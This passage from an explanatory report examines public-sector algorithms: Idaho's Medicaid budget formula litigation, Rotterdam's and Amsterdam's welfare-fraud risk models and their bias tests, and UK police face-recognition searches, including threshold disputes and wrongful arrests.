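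The data problem came out when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Snow under oath and hired their own expert. The formula alone would not have exposed it, because a list of dollar amounts does not show how many records were discarded to produce it. Few participants could have paid for such an inquiry. In 2016 Winmill ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs $400,234.26 in legal fees for four years of work, which included investigating the formula.

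In an ordinary appeal, a 2011 state law let officials raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the law nor the department defined the phrase. People who lost the first review received no reasons. They could look at parts of their own test booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher said copying would cost it money and spoil the test.

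Christensen said that the department did not expect participants to handle the letters alone, since they had guardians and planning teams. But almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator in March 2015, and the department did not specifically pay team members for time spent on appeals. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help and that most could not read the letter.

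### The 2016 ruling and the settlement

The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and an appeals court had already held in this case that the benefits counted as property. To decide what process the state owed, Winmill weighed the participants' interest in their benefits, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. He held that the formula's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He also held that people needed written standards, reasons for a refusal, access to their test scores and a competent helper before the state could confirm a cut.

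The plaintiffs won on due process without having to prove that the state meant to harm them, though Winmill dismissed their claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face. Due process also led to the formula's disclosure, because people cannot contest a figure without knowing how the state calculated it. In June 2016, under a partial settlement, Winmill declared that participants and the public had a right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods, models and tools. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also rejected the use of two public-records exemptions to withhold this material, though its ruling did not cover the test booklet.

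Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, Winmill told the parties to produce a plan for improving and regularly testing it. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the department went further and agreed to replace the formula, without admitting liability. The aim was to finish within 24 months of a first meeting with the outside consultants, the Human Services Research Institute.

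In the meantime each participant would keep the highest budget they had received since 1 July 2011, unless the old formula produced a higher one. The department would pay trained coordinators to help with appeals and give people copies of their completed test booklets on request. This arrangement protected existing participants better than newcomers, who had no earlier budget to keep and would get their first one from the old formula.

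### The missing replacement

The department chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale–Adult (SIS-A), after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three options. When the work ran late, Winmill set a deadline of June 2022. The department missed it, partly because it had accepted extra federal pandemic funding. Federal officials said the department would have to run the old and new assessments side by side while the funding conditions applied. The department considered this too great a burden on participants and put off the change until after March 2024.

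The other obstacle was secrecy about the SIS-A user's manual, which the plaintiffs requested but the publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let participants have. The department argued that wide circulation could invalidate the assessment and end the contract, and that its budget letters would already contain everything people needed for an appeal. In August 2023 Winmill ruled against the department. His decision also allowed it to find a different assessment that did not withhold such information, as Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports. Twenty other states and the District of Columbia then used the publisher's assessment. The publisher later stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

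Winmill held the department in civil contempt in March 2025. In his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), he accepted that the department had chosen the SIS-A reasonably and that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. He faulted it for delaying the change on its own authority when it could have looked for money to run both systems or asked him for more time. He wrote that whether the department had substantially complied was "a close call", and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. By then, a court-appointed special master, Ruby Moore, was helping the two sides choose another assessment.

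By September 2025 the state had narrowed its choice of a replacement to three options, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare posted a final recommendation in February 2026, a report by the special master on 13 October and information about a "LON" pilot on 21 October. The pilot is apparently a trial of the new assessment, so it seems the replacement was still being tested more than fourteen years after the lawsuit began.

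The delay has also affected care providers. In 2022 the state legislature approved money for higher provider payments, some of it tied to the new budget system. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes that part as "no longer relevant" because the department had started over, and suggests removing it. News From The States (2026) reported that lawmakers then cut payments for residential support by $21.8 million for the financial year that began on 1 July 2026. One provider warned that the cuts could force some providers to close.

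## Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam used models to decide which welfare claimants their staff should investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already receiving benefits. Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on new applications in 2023, after several years of work to make it fair. Both cities trained their models on past investigations, so they had labels only for people someone had chosen to investigate.

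Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years obtaining and testing Rotterdam's model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the city handed over the model file and code but withheld the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of each variable instead, and the journalists found real records, without names or labels, in the charts' source code. They published their results with WIRED magazine in an article also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

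### How Rotterdam scored people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. The consulting firm Accenture helped the city build a model that gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, and Rotterdam took over its development in 2018. Officials ranked recipients by score, treated the top 10% as high-risk and selected about 1,000 people for investigation in an average year. Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address, while others included home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

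The model used 315 variables and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person's record using up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and then gave it a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The software added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to get the score. Because men and women could go down different branches, the same trait could raise a man's score and lower a woman's.

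Some variables had lost their meaning before they reached the model. Fifty-four variables came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as praise. Another variable stored a person's language as a number, but about half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what that code meant.

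The label also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, which are common because recipients must promptly report even small changes in their finances or living situation.

The city's developers had caught one fault early. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the first data they received showed most characteristics only as they stood after an investigation had ended. A model trained on these data could have "predicted" a violation from changes the investigation had caused, and would have been useless for choosing whom to investigate next. The team obtained 44 more tables covering about 80,000 people, but without a proper description of their contents.

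### Selective labels

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of the city's recipients. The difference arose because the city had chosen only some of these people at random. It investigated others after anonymous tips or in themed checks, for example on all the men in one postcode.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 50 rule-breakers. The city checks 100 people from the first group at random and finds 5 rule-breakers. It checks 100 people from the second group after tip-offs and finds 20. The records show a violation rate of 5% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the model learns a fourfold difference that does not exist.

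Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

P(violation | checked) = P(checked | violation) × P(violation) / P(checked)

In both groups, 5% of people break the rules and the city checks 10% of people. But it checks only 5 of the 50 rule-breakers in the first group, or 10%, and 20 of the 50 in the second, or 40%. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 5% for the first group and 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 20% for the second. The tip-offs were good at finding rule-breakers, but a model with a variable for the group and none for the tip-off will associate the higher rate with the group.

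If the city acted on this lesson, the model would send investigators to the second group, where they would now find fewer violations. Of the 900 people in each group whom the city has not yet checked, 30 in the second are rule-breakers, compared with 45 in the first. Held-out records would contain the same false difference, so the city could expose the mistake only by testing the model on randomly chosen cases.

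Rotterdam kept making random checks while it used the model, but it would not tell the journalists which records came from those checks or what each investigation had found. Braun and colleagues therefore could not establish which groups looked worse in the data because of how cases were selected. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, raised this problem in the 2017–18 session, asking how to keep such a model from discriminating when fraud might be just as common in neighbourhoods nobody checked.

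The selection also underrepresented people under 27. They made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative file of this size would have had about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's had 52.

### Which traits raised scores

To isolate the effect of a trait, Braun and colleagues made copies of the training records that differed only in that trait and ran each copy through the model. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold. When every record listed poor Dutch skills, about 2.2 times as many people exceeded the threshold as when every record listed good Dutch skills. Women were 1.25 times as likely to exceed it as otherwise identical men.

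Age had the largest effect of any single trait. Changing only people's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher, although the training data included few people under 27. Combinations of traits had larger effects. When the journalists gave every record the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave every record the traits of a single Dutch man.

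These experiments show how the model scored people, but not how often its scores were wrong. Young people or parents might have broken the rules more often, and checking that would have required the labels. Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child.

According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, Rotterdam's model did not process age or health status. But age was the most important variable in the file that the journalists ran for their reconstruction. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) also lists ADHD and visits to a psychologist among the variables Rotterdam used.

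### Whether the model beat chance

Rotterdam's 2017 pilot compared 151 people with high scores to a randomly chosen control group. Investigators ended or reclaimed benefits for about 40% of the high scorers and 30% of the controls. They ended benefits entirely for 22% of the high scorers and 9% of the controls, a difference the project team considered statistically significant. The team concluded that the model worked and was ready for large-scale use. It projected savings of about €2 million a year if the city used the scores for 3,000 re-examinations.

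According to later internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. If random checks found violations in 21% of cases, checks on people the model selected would have found them in about 32%, and roughly two out of three of those people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's own performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". The curve covers the whole ranking, so a model can look poor on it and still do somewhat better than chance among the highest scorers. That seems to have been true here, but the gain is small for a system that used hundreds of details about each person.

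### How Rotterdam stopped

Accenture had advertised "unbiased citizen outcomes", the Pulitzer Center reports. In April 2021 Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent audit office, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy for origin. It also found that residents could not tell what part the model had played in their invitation to an investigation. The trade union FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a civil-rights group, asked the city council to halt such profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

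The city executive accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations, but alderman Richard Moti insisted that year that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Rotterdam's own tests had found some groups over-represented among high scorers. The city changed its selection of variables four times without solving the problem, and suspended the model in late 2021. It ended work on a successor because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin. The suspension came more than a year before the journalists published their 2023 investigation, although the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits that investigation with forcing it.

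By then the city had investigated thousands of people because of high scores and ended benefits for hundreds of them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. These totals presumably include some people who had broken the rules, and a caseworker made the decision in each case. The harm to people who had done nothing wrong was often the investigation itself. One mother complained that investigators had searched her laundry and asked her intimate questions in front of her children, and an official review upheld her complaint.

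### The childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. Over six years, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Officials used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate, and the Dutch data-protection authority criticised it for using Dutch nationality as a variable. Braun and colleagues caution that the extent of its role remains unclear. A risk score could bring a family under suspicion, but officials made the accusations and demanded the money back under rules that parliament had passed, which a fairer model would not have changed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor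 mens en recht* (2024) that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation had laid the basis for much of the misery.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides which ones to pass to investigators. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

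Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the model's code and on results that the city calculated at the journalists' request. Lighthouse Reports worked on the investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model used 15 variables, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable contributed to a score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department, where an employee first checked whether it needed investigating.

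The training data were less carefully designed. They came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of cases. The city acknowledged that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had treated people of one nationality more harshly, the model could learn to do the same even without nationality as an input, because other variables might reveal it.

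The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. In the results for the first model, the answer depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

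The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised all four measures. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were investigation-worthy. If the model flagged the same share of each group and was wrong about the same share of those it flagged, it would wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. But a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the wrong flags would fall on a smaller share of that group, and the third measure would still be higher for them unless the model produced no false positives.

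### The first bias test and the repair

The city tried the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

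Unusually, Amsterdam ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were less biased overall than the model, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

The city tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each record counts when the software adjusts the model:

weighted training error = w₁ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

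Amsterdam weighted its training records to even out the rates at which Western and non-Western applicants were labelled investigation-worthy. In a hypothetical example, investigators give that label to 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. A weight of 1.25 makes the 40 records count as 50, and a weight of 0.83 makes the 60 count as about 50. The unlabelled records get the reverse, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants, which keeps each group's total at about 100. The model then learns from data in which both groups have a rate of 50%.

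Reweighting removes a difference between groups without correcting any individual label, whether the difference came from biased caseworkers or from the applications themselves. It covers only the groups the developers choose, and Amsterdam chose nationality. On the old applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, but men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The city had not tested for parenthood, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

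### The live pilot

Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on live applications in 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time applicants it flagged could be investigated.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Reweighting had produced nearly equal results across groups on applications from 2021 and 2022, but not on those that arrived a year later. With only 1,600 applications divided among several groups, chance may explain part of the change, and nobody has established the cause of the rest.

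The model also flagged more people than the city intended, which is easier to explain. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 25% of those that do not. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 42 correctly and about 233 wrongly. Amsterdam trained its model on data like the first case and used it on applications that were probably much closer to the second. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold of 0.56, but this would not have explained or reliably removed the new bias.

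Accounts of the pilot's success differ. The city's own project summary on openresearch.amsterdam states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that investigations increased, while the share that uncovered a problem hardly improved. Their account is better supported because it uses counts for each group that the city supplied, while the summary gives no figures. But the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it ran the journalists' tests. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months for comparison.

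In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about another year to refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. The council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It has not published how many applicants were needlessly investigated because of the pilot.

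### Whether cities should try again

Smart Check's defenders saw it as a responsible experiment because Amsterdam measured bias before using the model on live cases, gave outsiders the means to check its work and stopped when the results were poor. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regretted that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city knew were biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. By June 2025, the city had several times postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

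The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) supports part of this argument. It warns that withdrawing an algorithm also carries risks, because civil servants then have to do more work by hand and get fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates that advised Amsterdam examined the city's plan in 2021. In response, the city dropped age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. This was an objection to the project itself and would apply even if the model were unbiased.

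Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, doubted that any test could be complete. A model with equal results for migrants and for women might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. As the groups get more specific, they soon become too small to check. The worse results for parents partly support his view. He suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

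El Aazani and colleagues, who wrote advice on Rotterdam's model for the non-profit Algorithm Audit, would allow profiling under strict conditions, alongside random checks and selection by experts. They consider models as complex as Rotterdam's too hard to explain. They accept age as a variable but reject gender, postcode, low literacy and the number of children. They would also give cities more freedom if re-examinations were used to help people correct mistakes. Such re-examinations would reduce the harm of a false positive, which neither Rotterdam's changes of variables nor Amsterdam's new weights did. The random checks seem the most useful part of the advice for improving the data, because they give a city labels that do not depend on earlier suspicions.

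### Comparable systems by 2026

Dutch experts are working on a national technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. Eindhoven University of Technology's report *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how far numerical tests match the legal test. Written rules may not be enough in any case. Utrecht's audit office found that city staff did not always follow the city's rules on responsible use of algorithms (Rekenkamer Utrecht, *Publiekssamenvatting Rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'*, 2025).

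In 2025, campaigners were taking CNAF, France's national welfare authority, to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. CNAF had confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. The outcome of the case is unclear.

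## Police face searches in the United Kingdom and wrongful arrests

Police across the United Kingdom use face-recognition software to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and social media. The German company Cognitec developed the software and trained it on pictures of faces. Police use it to search custody photographs, which officers take when they detain someone. Unrepresentative training data could make the software confuse people from some groups more often than others. The custody photographs can also cause errors, for example if police keep one they should have deleted and it later resembles a suspect.

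### How a retrospective search works

Police run retrospective searches after an event, whereas live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its software test states that forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. POST, a research office in Parliament, gives a lower figure of 16.5 million facial records. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that searches rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade.

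An officer uploads a picture, called the probe image, of the unknown person. The software finds the face, turns its features into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each custody photograph, giving each photograph a similarity score. It excludes photographs that score below the match threshold and ranks the rest as candidates. A lower threshold makes the list more likely to include the right person, but also more likely to include the wrong people.

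A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who also checks it. The Home Office says a match is intelligence and not evidence, and that investigators must always look for supporting information before they act.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version the police use, FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some pictures resembled custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary shots taken indoors and outdoors.

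The researchers hid the volunteers among about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. They used about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men, so that no group had more potential lookalikes than another. They ran 3,513 searches with another photograph of the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without one. The second set gave the false positive identification rate:

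false positive identification rate = searches for absent people that returned a candidate / all searches for absent people

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. But it would also have returned a stranger's photograph in every search for someone who wasn't in it. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The second column covers searches for people in the database, and the others give false positive identification rates.

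| Threshold | True matches returned | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would wrongly return a candidate about 40 times if the people were Asian, 55 times if they were Black and less than once if they were White. The figure would be 99 for Black women and 4 for Black men. People under 42 also had more false positives than older people.

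Chance is unlikely to explain why the White rate is so much lower than the other two, but it could explain the difference between the Asian and Black rates. The exact ratios are unreliable. The White rate has a standard error as large as the rate, which suggests that it is based on a single false match. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a rough 95% range of 5% to 15%.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives but created a different disparity, in missed matches. Per 1,000 searches in each group for people in the database, the software would miss about 21 Asian, 87 White and 131 Black people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but it does not put the wrong person under suspicion, as a false positive can.

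How far an officer can trust a candidate also depends on how often suspects are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black suspects at a threshold of 0.8, and only 100 of the suspects have a custody photograph. The software would return the right person in about 99 searches and only wrong candidates in about 50 of the other 900. A third of the searches that produce a candidate would point to the wrong person. For White suspects, under the same assumptions, the figure would be less than 1 in 200.

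### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

These rates do not transfer directly to the police database, which is about 106 times as large as the one in the test. Each extra photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. If each batch of 180,000 photographs had the same independent chance q of producing a false match, the rate for k batches would be:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 2.7% and k = 106, the result is over 90%. The true figure is probably lower because some people appear in many photographs, so the chances are not independent. Real probe images also differ from the test images, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so police may need a different threshold for blurred camera footage.

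If the 19 million photographs in the database followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022, about 190,000 would show Black women and 13 million would show White men. The test had about 30,000 of each. Both groups would face more lookalikes, but the increase would be much larger for White men, so the real ratio between the groups could be smaller than in the test.

The laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people police searched for matched the same arrest figures, still using the balanced database and with a threshold of 0.7. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but 27% of wrong candidates, White men 69% and 29%, and Black women 1% and 9%. When searches were spread evenly across the groups, Black women made up 37% of wrong candidates. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias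 in the algorithm does.

### The threshold dispute

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe internal papers of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

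The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a potential match. According to the council's papers, the change reduced the effect of bias across race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

These figures count all lost leads, including some that would have pointed to the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Most of the lost candidates may have been wrong, or true matches may score much lower on poor camera footage, as the forces' complaints would imply. To find out, police would have to check the lost candidates against cases in which they later established the suspect's identity.

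A setting of 0.85 might have been a workable compromise. At that setting, the software returned 97.4% of true matches and produced a false positive in 0.2% of searches for people who were not in the database. These results again come from clean photographs and a small database, so police would have had to test the setting on their own images.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office said in its summary that the software returned over 99% of true matches at the police setting. The laboratory's results suggest that this rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities were large.

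Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. The police chiefs held that trained people would catch the errors. The laboratory did not test whether they would, because it measured only the software's output.

### The 2025 disclosure

According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests had already found in 2022 that the upgraded software produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Jones (2026) said that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025.

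The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. That was about 20 months after the first findings. The association of police and crime commissioners (APCC, 2025) criticised the "in-built bias" and said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

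The Home Office replied that it had bought a better algorithm, reissued guidance to users and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 had made the software more accurate and much less biased. If so, police could have reduced errors and bias by upgrading, without changing supplier.

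### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home he shares with his parents in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he said he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a face search had matched him with camera footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury said the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am.

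Choudhury complained and is claiming damages. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said officers had themselves compared the images and had not engaged in racial profiling. It saw no need to raise his case for wider learning, because a review of face recognition was already under way.

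Two errors led to the arrest. The software returned a man who was not the burglar, and officers then agreed that he looked like the man in the footage. The software selects the photographs that most resemble the suspect, so an innocent candidate is likely to look similar, and a person who compares the same two pictures adds little independent evidence. Checking where Choudhury had been that day would have added more. The force's published defence relies on the visual comparison, which is not enough under the Home Office's procedure.

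Bias in the software may have contributed. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.8, searches for Asian men who were not in the database produced a false positive 5.3% of the time, while equivalent searches for White men produced none. But these rates cannot explain an individual match. It is also unclear whether the higher threshold used in 2024 would have kept Choudhury off the list, because that depends on the score his photograph received.

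### Why police had his photograph

Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him and took no further action, but kept the picture.

The fault was that police still had Choudhury's photograph. A check for wrong names or corrupted files would not have found this, because the photograph did show Choudhury. According to Wilding, a judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. In 2021 Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner, found that forces were still keeping most custody photographs indefinitely, whether or not the person had been convicted. Two years later he said the problem continued.

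Choudhury's second arrest made his position worse because police took another photograph of him. The laboratory notes that storing several images of one person makes a match more likely. This helps when the person is the suspect, but it also gives the software more chances to confuse an innocent person with someone else. Choudhury also sometimes needs security clearance for work, and then has to answer questions about past arrests.

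Other custody photographs are technically unsuitable for searching. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that a software problem at Police Scotland made custody images smaller than the recommended minimum. The force then compressed them so heavily that the national database could not use them for face searches. The finding comes from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, which also counted 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24. This kind of fault would mainly cause missed matches, but poor pictures can also contribute to false ones. Poor pictures were among the failings for which the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

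### Other mistaken arrests

According to police chiefs' papers from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a person may never learn that a face search was involved, and Choudhury found out only after he complained.

South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences and held for 13 hours. Wilding reports that he was 32nd on the software's list of suggested matches. The people who read the list decided to pursue him despite this low ranking. The force apologised for a service that was "not acceptable in this case".

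In the United States, police generally need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in which officers treated possible matches from the software as probable cause when they should have treated them as leads.

A similar mistake in the United States lasted much longer. According to US press reports, Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a face search linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A detective had looked at her driving-licence photograph and social-media pictures and thought she resembled the suspect. Bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she has since sued. As with Choudhury, an officer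 compared the images and repeated the software's mistake, which records of the person's whereabouts could have exposed before the arrest.

### The police inspection

The UK inspectorate published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, states that some investigators did not know that search results were only intelligence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, which led to "inappropriate investigative action" in a few cases.

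These findings undermine the police's argument for returning to the lower threshold, which was that human review would make up for the software's bias. Inspectors also found that some users had searched with blurred images or images of several faces, and that forces still held custody photographs they should have deleted. Jones had told Parliament that the inspection would look at whether face searches had led to wrongful arrests. It is unclear whether the inspectors were able to count any.

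Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, said police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The regulator had separately audited five forces and found they complied better with data-protection law in live face recognition than in retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

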